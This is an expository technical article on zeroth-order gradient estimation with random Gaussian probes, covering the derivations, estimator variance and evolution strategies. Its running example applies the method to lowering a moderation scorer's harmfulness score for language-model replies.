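# Zeroth-order gradient estimation with random Gaussian probes for black-box models and scorers

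## Optimising a system that can only be queried

Zeroth-order gradient estimation is a set of techniques for finding how to change a system's input to raise or lower a score of its output, when nobody can see inside the system. The experimenter scores the system's output on an input and on slightly altered versions of it, then infers from the differences in score which alterations help. The name comes from calculus, where a slope is a first derivative and the function's own value counts as the zeroth, so a zeroth-order optimisation method uses only function values. Random Gaussian probes are one way to choose the alterations. They change every number in the input at once, each by its own random amount drawn from a bell-curve distribution.

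Statisticians were studying problems of this kind by the early 1950s. Machine learning has made them common because, as *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) points out, companies run the most powerful generative models on their own servers and outsiders can only query them.

### Gradients, and what backpropagation needs

Let $\Phi(x)$ be a score that depends on $n$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. Its gradient, $\nabla\Phi(x)$, is a list of $n$ slopes, where the $i$-th entry is the rate at which $\Phi$ changes when $x_i$ alone grows a little. Taken together, the slopes give the direction in which $\Phi$ climbs fastest, and the opposite direction is the one in which it falls fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step downhill, measures the slopes again, and repeats:

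$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta\,\nabla\Phi(x_k),$$

where $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Blind search is a poor substitute once $x$ has thousands of entries. A random change is then almost at right angles to the direction that matters, and it leaves the score roughly where it was.

A concrete case helps here. A language model $f$ receives a prompt and writes a reply. A moderation service $h$, the scorer, reads the reply and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how harmful it is. Chaining the two gives the composite objective

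$$\Phi(x) = h(f(x)),$$

the harmfulness of the reply as a function of the prompt. One query means one evaluation of $\Phi$: the model writes one reply and the service scores it. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, built exactly this arrangement in order to push $\Phi$ down. Their scorer is the moderation service that OpenAI offers free of charge, which returns a separate score for each of 13 categories such as harassment, self-harm and violence. They take the largest of the 13, so a reply counts as safe only if it scores low on all of them. The same two researchers had earlier used the same construction with a different scorer, a toxicity rater called Perspective, as Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, describe. Nothing about $\Phi$ is special to text, either. If $f$ is an image classifier, $h$ might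 simply read off the probability of the correct class.

The $x$ in this example is a grid of numbers representing the prompt, since one cannot add 0.01 to a sentence. A language model first cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a fixed vector of $d$ numbers for each, called the token embedding. A prompt of $T$ tokens thus becomes a grid of $n = T \times d$ numbers. The rest of the network works only from this grid, so one can nudge its numbers instead of the text.

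Backpropagation is the standard way to get a gradient out of a neural network. The network is a long sequence of simple operations, each with a known derivative, and the chain rule multiplies those derivatives together from the output back to the input. For a smooth model and a smooth scorer the result is

$$\nabla\Phi(x) = J_f(x)^{\top}\,\nabla h(f(x)),$$

where $J_f(x)$ is the table of slopes of every output of $f$ with respect to every input. Computing it takes the weights of the network and the intermediate values at each layer. It also takes both factors. In the moderation example $h$ runs on somebody else's servers, so $\nabla h$ is missing however well one knows $f$. There is a further break in the middle of the chain: the model writes by picking one token after another, and a switch from one token to another is a jump with no slope. Saglam and Kalogerias add a practical objection,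 that backpropagating through a large language model costs too much at the moment of use, and restrict themselves to running the model forwards.

Engineers have long faced this difficulty. In *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, Spall (1998) groups backpropagation with other methods that require detailed knowledge of how the parameters determine the loss. That knowledge can be very hard to get for a nonlinear controller. Methods that approximate the gradient from measured losses don't need it.

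### How much access is enough

People who want to optimise an input may have anything from the whole model to a bare text box:

- With the weights, one can run the model, inspect it and differentiate it. Backpropagation then works through $f$, though still not through a closed scorer.
- With the input embeddings, one can feed the model arbitrary numbers in place of the vectors that belong to real tokens, and see what it writes.
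- With output probabilities or scores, one gets a graded number back, such as a classifier's confidence in each class.
- With labels or text only, one sees the winning class or the finished reply.

The method needs an input that can change by small amounts and a graded numerical output, which can come from any component of the system. An image service that accepts pixels and returns confidences meets both conditions through its ordinary public interface. A chat service that accepts only typed text does not meet the first condition, even if it returns probabilities. The model in the moderation example returns only text, but the second condition is still met because the scorer turns that text into a number.

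OpenAI also returns a true/false flag for each reply, but the flag can't replace the score. A small change to the prompt nearly always leaves the flag unchanged, so the difference is zero and gives no information about the slope. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibrating, so scores taken years apart may not be comparable, though scores taken within the same minute are.

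Papers differ in what they call a "black box". Saglam and Kalogerias use the term for a model whose embeddings they can set, since they never touch its weights or internal activations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as sending queries and observing outputs. Access to input embeddings, hidden activations or log-probabilities is grey-box in its taxonomy, and white-box access adds gradients and fine-tuning. By that standard, the moderation example is a grey-box method.

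This distinction determines who can use the technique on a language model. Most current third-party evaluations have black-box access in the narrow sense, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), so an outside evaluator of a closed model usually cannot set its embeddings. *Diff Mining* (2026) mentions that some hosting services return the top log-probabilities at each step as well as text, though the number returned varies and may be as low as five. These give the evaluator more information about the output but no way to set the input embeddings. Providers also have a reason to limit access to log-probabilities, since Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use them to reconstruct details of a model's architecture.

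In practice, embedding-level methods run on open-weight models, so whoever can set the embeddings generally has the weights as well. In the running example, only the scorer has to be treated as a black box. The language model is treated as one for reasons of cost and convenience.

### One coordinate at a time

The obvious way to estimate a gradient from queries follows its definition. Score the input as it stands. Then add a small amount $c$ to the first number, leave the rest alone, score again, and divide the change in score by $c$:

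$$\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{\Phi(x + c\,e_i) - \Phi(x)}{c},$$

where $e_i$ is the vector with a one in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Do the same for every other coordinate. The unaltered input needs scoring only once, so a full gradient costs $n + 1$ queries. (Stepping both ways from $x$, which is more accurate, costs $2n$.)

This is sensible for small problems, but not for a prompt. The prompt lengths below come from the two benchmarks that Saglam and Kalogerias used, WildJailbreak and HarmBench. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests hidden inside role-play and similar framing, while HarmBench contains direct ones. The embedding width, $d = 4{,}096$, is that of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta.

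| Input | Dimension $n$ | Queries for one gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale image, 28 × 28 pixels | 784 | 785 |
| Colour image, 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 3,073 |
| Median HarmBench prompt, 17 tokens | 69,632 | 69,633 |
| Median harmful WildJailbreak prompt, 126 tokens | 516,096 | 516,097 |
| Longest harmful WildJailbreak prompt, 614 tokens | 2,514,944 | 2,514,945 |

At one query per second, the measurements for a single step on the 126-token prompt would take about six days. They would probably also be poor, because shifting one number out of half a million will rarely change the reply, and a model that samples its words can give a slightly different reply to the same input anyway.

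### Moving everything at once

The alternative is to perturb all the coordinates together. This method draws a vector $u$ of $n$ random numbers, scales it by a small factor $\mu$, and compares the score at $x + \mu u$ with the score at $x$. Two queries give the slope of $\Phi$ along $u$, whether $n$ is 10 or 516,096. But this slope mixes together the slopes along all $n$ coordinates, and separating them requires averaging over different random directions. Saglam and Kalogerias average over eight directions, so each step takes nine queries.

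This idea grew out of a line of work that began with a single variable. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1952), in *Stochastic Estimation of the Maximum of a Regression Function*, imagined a statistician who wants the highest point of an unknown function and can do nothing except take observations at points of their own choosing. Their scheme, as *An Adaptive Multidimensional Version of the Kiefer-Wolfowitz Stochastic Approximation Algorithm* restates it, looks a little to either side of the current point and moves towards the higher side:

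$$X_{k+1} = X_k + a_k\,\frac{\tilde f(X_k + c_k) - \tilde f(X_k - c_k)}{c_k}.$$

Here $\tilde f$ is a noisy observation of the function, and $a_k$ and $c_k$ are sequences fixed in advance that control the step size and the distance between the two observations. Under suitable conditions, the points converge in probability to the maximum. The natural extension to many variables is the coordinate-by-coordinate method, so the number of observations per step grows with the number of variables.

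Spall (1992), in *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation*, replaced the separate difference for each coordinate with a single difference taken by changing all coordinates at once. Random search directions were not new, but Spall's version became popular among engineers, and two applications in the 1998 overview help explain why. The first was timing traffic signals across a city, where each measurement requires observing real traffic. Finding a good plan by changing one signal at a time would have taken years or decades, while Spall estimated several months for changing them all together. The second was locating buried objects from electrical measurements at the surface. The simultaneous method converged in about 4 minutes on a 1990s desktop computer, compared with an estimated 6 to 7 hours for the coordinate-wise method.

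Mainstream optimisation had meanwhile largely given up on methods without derivatives. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, explains why. These methods were among the earliest proposed, and they were attractive because a program that computes a function is always simpler than one that computes its gradient. But they converged slowly and were hard to analyse theoretically; the Nelder–Mead method still had only an empirical justification. Then, in the early 1980s, researchers established that the whole gradient of any function built from an explicit sequence of differentiable operations can be computed automatically, with at most four times the computation needed for the function itself. This seemed clearly better than estimating the gradient from $n + 1$ function evaluations, and for several decades hardly anyone used derivative-free methods.

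Nesterov gives four reasons for the renewed interest in derivative-free methods. Some models exist only as old software that computes values and is impossible or too expensive to modify. Automatic differentiation has to store all its intermediate results, which may not fit in memory. Writing derivative code takes a skilled programmer, whose time may cost more than the extra computing. For functions with kinks, the gradient needs a more general definition, and the only known technique for computing it automatically increased the computation by a factor of order $n$. A closed moderation service largely fits the first description, though its software is new.

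Earlier researchers had shown that a random-direction scheme converges as the probes shrink, but they had given no explicit rules for choosing its parameters and no convergence rate. Nesterov supplied both for Gaussian directions, in a paper whose 2017 journal version was co-authored with Vladimir Spokoiny. The main result is that these methods usually need at most $n$ times as many iterations as ordinary gradient methods on convex (bowl-shaped) functions.

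That result seems to conflict with Spall's. Spall states that, under reasonably general conditions, simultaneous perturbation matches the accuracy of the coordinate-wise method after the same number of iterations, so it keeps the full $n$-fold saving in queries per iteration. In Nesterov's analysis, random directions require $n$ times as many iterations at two queries each, so matching the progress of one true gradient step takes about $2n$ queries, which is no better than going through the coordinates in turn. The two results apply to different situations. Spall's concerns long runs on noisy measurements, where many small steps average out the randomness of the directions, while Nesterov's is a worst-case guarantee for exact function values. Neither result guarantees much progress from nine queries in 516,096 dimensions, yet Saglam and Kalogerias report that one or two steps of nine queries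 each are typically enough.

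## How random probes yield a gradient estimate

The method estimates the $n$ numbers in the gradient of $\Phi$ from slopes along random probes. It multiplies each probe $u$ by the slope of $\Phi$ along $u$, which is a single number, and averages the products over many probes.

### A linear score

It's easiest to see why this works when the slopes are constant. Let $\Phi(x) = a^{\top}x + b$, whose gradient is the vector $a$ at every point. Going from $x$ to $x + \mu u$ changes the score by $\mu\,a^{\top}u$, so the slope along $u$ is $a^{\top}u$ for any probe scale. The $i$-th entry of the product $(a^{\top}u)\,u$ is

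$$a_i u_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j u_j u_i .$$

The first term contains the slope of interest, and the sum mixes in the slopes of all the other coordinates. The entries of $u$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so $u_i^2$ averages 1 and $u_j u_i$ averages 0. Only $a_i$ survives the averaging. For all coordinates at once, writing $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all possible probes and $I$ for the identity matrix,

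$$\mathbb{E}\left[(a^{\top}u)\,u\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[u u^{\top}\right] a = I a = a .$$

The average is exact in any number of dimensions, although an estimate from a few probes can land far from it.

A smooth curved function is nearly linear close to any point, and Nesterov shows that the result for linear functions carries over. Wherever $\Phi$ is differentiable, the exact slope along $u$, times $u$, averages to $\nabla\Phi(x)$. In practice, probes have a finite size and scorers can have kinks, so the average equals the gradient of a slightly different function.

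### The smoothed objective

That function is the smoothed objective, the average score over noisy copies of the input:

$$\Phi_\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(x + \mu u)\right] = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{n/2}} \int \Phi(x + \mu u)\, e^{-\|u\|^2/2}\, du .$$

In the moderation example, $\Phi_\mu$ is the average harmfulness of replies to many slightly perturbed versions of the prompt. Deriving its gradient takes three steps, which Luo, Xu and Dong (2020) write out line by line in *Derivative-free global minimization for a class of multiple minima problems*.

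The first step is a change of variables. Let $y = x + \mu u$ be the perturbed input, so that $u = (y - x)/\mu$ and $du = dy/\mu^n$:

$$\Phi_\mu(x) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{n/2}\mu^n} \int \Phi(y)\, e^{-\|y - x\|^2/(2\mu^2)}\, dy .$$

Now $x$ no longer appears inside $\Phi$. It appears only in the Gaussian, whose derivative everybody knows, so the second step is to differentiate that:

$$\nabla_x\, e^{-\|y - x\|^2/(2\mu^2)} = \frac{y - x}{\mu^2}\, e^{-\|y - x\|^2/(2\mu^2)} .$$

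Changing back to $u$ turns the factor $(y - x)/\mu^2$ into $u/\mu$, which gives

$$\nabla \Phi_\mu(x) = \frac{1}{\mu}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(x + \mu u)\, u\right].$$

The third step is to subtract a baseline. The score at the unperturbed input, $\Phi(x)$, is the same for every probe, so $\mathbb{E}[\Phi(x)\,u] = \Phi(x)\,\mathbb{E}[u] = 0$. Subtracting it costs nothing in expectation:

$$\nabla \Phi_\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\Phi(x + \mu u) - \Phi(x)}{\mu}\, u\right].$$

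This is the smoothing identity. Its right-hand side contains only function values, and the derivation never differentiates $\Phi$. The derivation does move a derivative inside an integral, which is valid under certain conditions. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) states that these conditions usually hold in machine learning. With Gaussian noise, they hold for any score confined to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1.

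Smoothing therefore gives a gradient to functions that lack one. For example, $\Phi(x) = |x|$ has a kink at 0, where its slope jumps from $-1$ to $+1$. The slope of its smoothed version at $x$ is the probability that a noisy copy of $x$ lands to the right of 0, minus the probability that it lands to the left. This slope is 0 at $x = 0$, 0.68 at $x = \mu$ and 0.997 at $x = 3\mu$, so it changes gradually instead of jumping.

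The theory usually assumes that $\Phi$ is Lipschitz, meaning that the score changes by at most some constant $L$ times the distance moved. A Lipschitz function can have kinks but no jumps. Nesterov proves that its smoothed version is differentiable everywhere, with a gradient that is itself Lipschitz with constant $2\sqrt{n}\,L/\mu$, so smaller probes permit sharper bends. Stronger results need more smoothness:

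| Assumption about $\Phi$ | What follows |
|---|---|
| Bounded, jumps allowed | $\Phi_\mu$ has a gradient, and the smoothing identity gives it |
| Lipschitz | $\Phi_\mu$ approaches $\Phi$ as $\mu$ shrinks, and the differences divided by $\mu$ don't blow up |
| Lipschitz gradient | $\nabla\Phi_\mu$ approaches $\nabla\Phi$ as $\mu$ shrinks |
| Lipschitz second derivatives | $\nabla\Phi_\mu$ approaches $\nabla\Phi$ faster, with the square of $\mu$ |

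Saglam and Kalogerias use the Lipschitz conditions to motivate their method, but acknowledge that queries cannot verify them. Even the weakest Lipschitz condition seems false for a language model that always picks the most probable next token, because the score can jump whenever one token replaces another. Only the first row of the table then applies, so the probes still estimate the gradient of the smoothed score, but the original score may have no gradient for it to approximate. If the model samples its tokens instead, the expected score changes continuously with the embeddings because the token probabilities do, but each query returns only a noisy estimate of that expected score.

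### Three estimators

Averaging over all possible probes is impossible, so in practice one draws $N$ of them and averages the results. The two expressions for $\nabla\Phi_\mu$ above give two estimators. The third uses the symmetry of the Gaussian. Because $-u$ is as likely as $u$, the backward difference $(\Phi(x) - \Phi(x - \mu u))/\mu$ can replace the forward one, and so can the mean of the two.

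| Estimator | Quantity averaged over the $N$ probes | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| One-point | $\dfrac{\Phi(x + \mu u)}{\mu}\,u$ | $N$ |
| Forward difference | $\dfrac{\Phi(x + \mu u) - \Phi(x)}{\mu}\,u$ | $N + 1$ |
| Central difference | $\dfrac{\Phi(x + \mu u) - \Phi(x - \mu u)}{2\mu}\,u$ | $2N$ |

All three estimators have the same expected value, $\nabla\Phi_\mu(x)$. *Generalizing Gaussian Smoothing for Random Search* (Gao and Sener, 2022) describes them as unbiased for the smoothed objective and biased for the original one. They differ in how many function evaluations they need and in how much their estimates vary from one set of probes to the next.

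The one-point estimator needs the fewest queries per probe, but its estimates vary so much that few people use it. Suppose every reply scores exactly 0.5, so that the true gradient is zero, and let $\mu = 0.01$. Each probe then contributes $0.5/0.01 = 50$ times $u$, all of it noise. With eight probes, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of about 18, and reducing that to 0.1 would take 250,000 probes. Halving $\mu$ would quadruple that number. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2021) note in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* that the variance grows without bound as $\mu$ goes to zero. The forward difference in this example is zero for every probe, which is the correct gradient.

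In general, a one-point term is roughly $\Phi(x)\,u/\mu$ plus the useful part, $(\nabla\Phi(x)^{\top}u)\,u$. As $\mu$ shrinks, the first part grows without limit while the second stays the same size. Subtracting $\Phi(x)$ removes the first part. For a Lipschitz function, the remaining term is then $u$ multiplied by a factor of magnitude at most $L\|u\|$, however small the probes. Nesterov credits this bound for his better guarantees than those of an earlier analysis that started from the one-point form. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) shows that the two estimators converge as $N$ grows, because their difference is a random vector with mean zero that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

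Since $\mathbb{E}[u] = 0$, any other fixed number could take the place of $\Phi(x)$. *Collective is different* (2025), a paper on self-organised patterning, derives the constant that minimises the total variance. Translated to Gaussian probes it is

$$c^{*} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(x + \mu u)\,\|u\|^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|u\|^2\right]} .$$

In high dimensions all Gaussian probes have nearly the same length, so $c^{*}$ is close to the plain average of the probes' scores, which requires no extra query. Because the average includes each probe's own score, using it as the baseline multiplies the expected estimate by $1 - 1/N$, which shortens it without changing its direction. Luo and colleagues instead subtract the lowest score among the probes, in place of the function's unknown minimum.

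### A worked example

Let $f(x, y) = x^2 + 3y$. At $(1, 2)$, $f$ equals 7 and its gradient is $(2, 3)$. Take $\mu = 0.1$ and two probes, $(0.5, -1.2)$ and $(1, 0.3)$.

The first probe moves the input to $(1.05, 1.88)$, where the function equals 6.7425. The change is $-0.2575$, so the forward slope is $-2.575$, and multiplying the probe by this slope gives $(-1.2875, 3.09)$. The second probe moves the input to $(1.1, 2.03)$, where the function equals 7.3, so the slope is 3.0 and the product is $(3.0, 0.9)$.

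| | Forward slope | Forward estimate | Central slope | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe $(0.5, -1.2)$ | −2.575 | (−1.2875, 3.09) | −2.6 | (−1.3, 3.12) |
| Probe $(1, 0.3)$ | 3.0 | (3.0, 0.9) | 2.9 | (2.9, 0.87) |
| Average | | (0.856, 1.995) | | (0.8, 1.995) |

The true slope along the first probe is $2 \times 0.5 + 3 \times (-1.2) = -2.6$. The forward difference is off by 0.025 because $x^2$ curves upwards. The central difference also uses the function's value at $(0.95, 2.12)$, which is 7.2625, and gives $(6.7425 - 7.2625)/0.2 = -2.6$ exactly. The curvature adds the same amount to both values, so it cancels in the subtraction.

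Even with the corrected slopes, the central estimate of the first coordinate is 0.8, slightly further from the true value of 2 than the forward estimate of 0.856. With only two probes, the choice of probes causes far more error than their size does. The curvature error would also vanish from the forward estimate with enough probes, because smoothing this particular function only adds the constant $\mu^2 = 0.01$ to it, so $\nabla f_\mu$ is also $(2, 3)$.

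Both estimates are still useful. The forward estimate is within about 10 degrees of the true gradient, which is easy in two dimensions but very hard in half a million. Given the same two probes, the one-point estimator returns about $(53, -30)$, or about $(526, -313)$ with $\mu = 0.01$.

### The full loop

One step of the method with forward differences goes as follows:

1. Query the score at the current input, $\Phi(x_k)$.
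2. Draw $N$ fresh probes $u_1, \dots, u_N$ from the standard Gaussian.
3. Query the score at each perturbed input $x_k + \mu u_i$.
4. Subtract $\Phi(x_k)$ from each of these scores and divide by $\mu$.
5. Multiply each probe by its slope and average the $N$ products to get the estimate $g_k$.
6. Set $x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta g_k$ to lower the score, or $x_k + \eta g_k$ to raise it.

The $N + 1$ queries within a step don't depend on one another, so Saglam and Kalogerias send them to the model as a single batch. The steps have to run in order.

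Most implementations add some safeguards. The length of $g_k$ can vary enormously between prompts and between steps, so no single $\eta$ suits them all. Saglam and Kalogerias, in their detoxification work, therefore divide the estimate by its own length:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta\, \frac{g_k}{\|g_k\|} .$$

Each step then has length $\eta$. In the worked example, one normalised step with $\eta = 0.1$ along the forward estimate lowers the function from 7 to 6.647, and a step along the exact gradient would have lowered it to 6.643. With normalisation, an estimate that is pure noise moves the input as far as an accurate one, so the distance moved does not indicate how accurate the estimate is. Luo and colleagues use a milder version that divides by the typical size of the score differences instead.

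A second safeguard is projection, which keeps the input within a region where the model's behaviour still makes sense. Saglam and Kalogerias compute the cosine similarity between the updated and original embeddings, which measures how closely their directions match. If it falls below a threshold, they move the embeddings back to the nearest permitted point. They also stop as soon as the score drops below 0.5. Perspective calibrates its scores as probabilities, so below 0.5 the text is more likely non-toxic than toxic, and going further would alter the input for little gain.

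### Kinship with evolution strategies

People working on quite different problems have arrived at the same formula. In statistics it is a case of the score-function estimator, where "score" has nothing to do with a scorer's output. It means the gradient of the logarithm of a probability density. For any suitable density $p(y; \theta)$ with parameters $\theta$,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y; \theta)\right].$$

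For a Gaussian with centre $x$ and scale $\mu$, the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the centre is $(y - x)/\mu^2 = u/\mu$, which gives the one-point formula. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* lists two other names for the estimator, the likelihood-ratio method and REINFORCE, a name familiar from reinforcement learning. It also gives an example where the formula fails. If $y$ is uniform between 0 and $\theta$, its average is $\theta/2$, so the true slope is $1/2$, but the formula returns $-1/2$ because changing $\theta$ changes which values of $y$ are possible. Gaussian noise avoids this problem because every value of $y$ is possible wherever the centre is.

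Evolution strategies came from engineering, where Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced them in the 1960s and 1970s as a loose imitation of natural selection. The procedure is to generate a batch of candidates, keep the best, mutate them slightly and repeat. In *Natural Evolution Strategies*, Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011) gave the idea a firmer basis by replacing the surviving candidates with a probability distribution. They use the score-function formula to estimate how the average fitness of a random draw depends on the distribution's centre and spread, then adjust both to increase that average.

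Wierstra and colleagues ran into the one-point estimator's weakness even on $z^2$ in one dimension, where the plain method could not settle on the minimum. The distribution has to narrow to locate the minimum precisely, but the updates become more unstable as it narrows. They suspect that this is a main reason why nobody had developed such methods earlier. Their remedy is the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the distribution. For the centre of a Gaussian, this amounts to multiplying the plain gradient by the square of the spread.

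In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) simplified the scheme by fixing the spread and moving only the centre. They perturbed the weights of neural networks that control simulated robots and play video games, whereas an input-steering method would perturb the input. As they point out, the simplified scheme is equivalent to Gaussian smoothing, because subtracting the score of the unperturbed network turns their estimator into a randomised finite difference. They evaluated probes in pairs $u$ and $-u$, which corresponds to the central difference, and replaced raw scores with ranks to limit the influence of outliers. The method parallelises well because machines that share a random seed can each reconstruct all the probes and need to exchange only the scores. With 1,440 processor cores, a simulated humanoid learned to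 walk in 10 minutes, compared with about 11 hours on a single 18-core machine.

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, dispute that evolution strategies are just finite differences. They argue that finite differences look for a single good point, whereas an evolution strategy looks for a cloud of points that is good on average. One of their test landscapes is a hill with its summit flattened to zero reward, which leaves a ring of high reward around a hole. With a spread of 0.16, the evolution strategy centred its cloud in the middle of the hole, since most of the points then fell on the ring. With a spread of 0.002, it stopped at the edge of the hole, as finite differences did. In another landscape, a wide cloud allowed the evolution strategy to cross a gap of zero reward where finite differences got stuck.

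The estimator follows $\nabla\Phi_\mu$ in both cases, but the practical consequence depends on how the final input is used. A person steering a language model runs that input without added noise, so a large $\mu$ risks producing a prompt that scores badly even though its neighbours all score well.

Recent work on language models shows how much the baseline contributes. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applied the method to fine-tuning, perturbing billions of weights at once, and follow-up experiments use just 30 probes per step. But *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) finds that training a language model from scratch needs large populations of probes and that a single direction per update is not enough.

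In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, on small Sudoku puzzles and an arithmetic game. For most of the training, all 30 perturbed models did worse than the unperturbed one, yet it kept improving. The same happened with an image classifier of only 60,000 parameters. This contradicts Salimans and colleagues, who had called it crucial that some perturbations beat the current network.

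Dailey and colleagues offer a geometrical explanation. Near a good solution, moving any substantial distance in a random direction lowers the score. In a space of billions of dimensions, all the probes have almost the same length, so their scores drop by roughly the same amount. The probes differ in how far each moves along the gradient. Dailey and colleagues subtract the average score of the 30 probes from each score and divide by the standard deviation, which removes the shared drop and leaves only relative performance. Using the unperturbed model's score as the baseline would leave the shared drop in every weight. It would still cancel in expectation, but with 30 probes it would add noise.

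They also tested whether following only the best of the 30 probes would work as well as averaging them. Each step used that probe, scaled down to the length of a normal update. The model still improved, but clearly less than with the weighted average of all 30.

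## How many probes are needed

The accuracy of a gradient estimate depends mainly on the number of probes $N$ and the dimension $n$. To isolate their effect, suppose that the scores are exact and that $\Phi$ is linear over the distance the probes cover. All the error then comes from the random choice of directions.

### The scatter of the estimate

A single probe gives the estimate $g = (\nabla\Phi^{\top}u)\,u$, which averages to the true gradient. To find its typical length, rotate the coordinate axes until the gradient points along the first one. A standard Gaussian vector has the same distribution in any rotated axes, so the entries of $u$ are still independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The slope along $u$ becomes $\|\nabla\Phi\|\,u_1$, and

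$$\|g\|^2 = \|\nabla\Phi\|^2\, u_1^2\,(u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots + u_n^2).$$

The average of $u_1^4$ is 3, and each of the other $n - 1$ products $u_1^2 u_j^2$ averages 1. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|^2 = (3 + n - 1)\,\|\nabla\Phi\|^2 = (n + 2)\,\|\nabla\Phi\|^2 .$$

The estimate is correct on average, but its root-mean-square length is about $\sqrt{n}$ times that of the gradient. Nearly all the excess is perpendicular to the gradient. Nesterov gives a factor of $n + 4$ for the mean squared length instead of the exact $n + 2$, because he bounds the average rather than computing it.

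Subtracting the squared length of the mean leaves a variance of $(n+1)\|\nabla\Phi\|^2$ for one probe. Averaging $N$ independent probes divides this by $N$, so the relative squared error is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|g - \nabla\Phi\|^2}{\|\nabla\Phi\|^2} = \frac{n+1}{N}.$$

For most purposes the direction of $g$ matters more than its length, since many implementations rescale it anyway. The component of $g$ along the gradient averages $\|\nabla\Phi\|$, and the root-mean-square length of $g$ is $\|\nabla\Phi\|\sqrt{(N+n+1)/N}$. Dividing one by the other gives the typical cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient:

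$$\cos \approx \sqrt{\frac{N}{N + n + 1}} .$$

A cosine of 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means a right angle. The table applies the two formulas to the image sizes and prompt lengths from the earlier examples. The last column uses the root-mean-square relative error, $\sqrt{(n+1)/N}$.

| Input | Dimension $n$ | Cosine with 8 probes | Probes for a cosine of 0.5 | Probes for a relative error of 0.5 |
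|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale image, 28 × 28 | 784 | 0.10 | 262 | 3,140 |
| Colour image, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.051 | 1,024 | 12,292 |
| 17-token prompt | 69,632 | 0.011 | 23,211 | 278,532 |
| 126-token prompt | 516,096 | 0.0039 | 172,032 | 2,064,388 |

For the 126-token prompt, eight probes give an estimate that is 89.8 degrees away from the true gradient and, before any rescaling, about 254 times too long. A better way of combining the same eight slopes would hardly reduce the angle. The slopes measure the gradient along only eight directions out of 516,096, and the best estimate from them is the gradient's projection onto those directions. That projection typically has a cosine of $\sqrt{N/n}$ with the true gradient, which is 0.0039, the same as for the original estimate.

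This is still better than stepping at random. A random direction has a typical cosine of 0.0014 in either sense, so half the time it leads the wrong way. For the estimate,

$$g^{\top}\nabla\Phi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\nabla\Phi^{\top}u_i)^2 ,$$

which is never negative. Eight probes therefore buy the right sign and 2.8 times the alignment, as long as the scores are exact and the objective is close to linear.

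### How scatter slows the descent

On a perfectly linear objective a poor cosine would not matter much, because a step 254 times as long would make up for it. Curvature is what makes long sideways steps expensive. Let $L$ now be a bound on how fast the gradient changes from point to point. A step $-\eta g$ then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Phi(x - \eta g) \le \Phi(x) - \eta\,\|\nabla\Phi\|^2 + \frac{L\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|^2 .$$

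The middle term is the gain from moving downhill, and the last term bounds how much curvature can reduce that gain. For the exact gradient, the best step size is $1/L$ and the guaranteed drop is $\|\nabla\Phi\|^2/(2L)$. For the estimate, $\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2$ is $(N+n+1)/N$ times $\|\nabla\Phi\|^2$, so the best step size and the guaranteed drop both shrink by that factor. The remaining fraction of the drop, $N/(N+n+1)$, is the square of the cosine.

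With eight probes in 516,096 dimensions, one step is guaranteed about 1/64,500 of the progress of an exact gradient step. Nesterov gets his factor of $n$ in iterations by applying this kind of bound to a whole run. After $k$ steps on a smooth convex function, gradient descent is within order $1/k$ of the minimum and his one-probe method is within order $n/k$. His accelerated version is within order $n^2/k^2$, compared with $1/k^2$ for the accelerated gradient method, so the factor in iterations is again $n$. For functions with kinks, the factor is still $n$ if the slopes along the probes are exact, but it rises to order $n^2$ in his guarantee for finite differences.

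### Lower bounds

Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) showed in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* that no algorithm can avoid the factor $n$ in the worst case. They consider a convex objective that an optimiser observes only through random samples, with two evaluations allowed per sample. A method given each sample's full gradient needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations to come within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. With two function values per iteration instead, $n/\varepsilon^2$ iterations are necessary and sufficient, up to constant factors.

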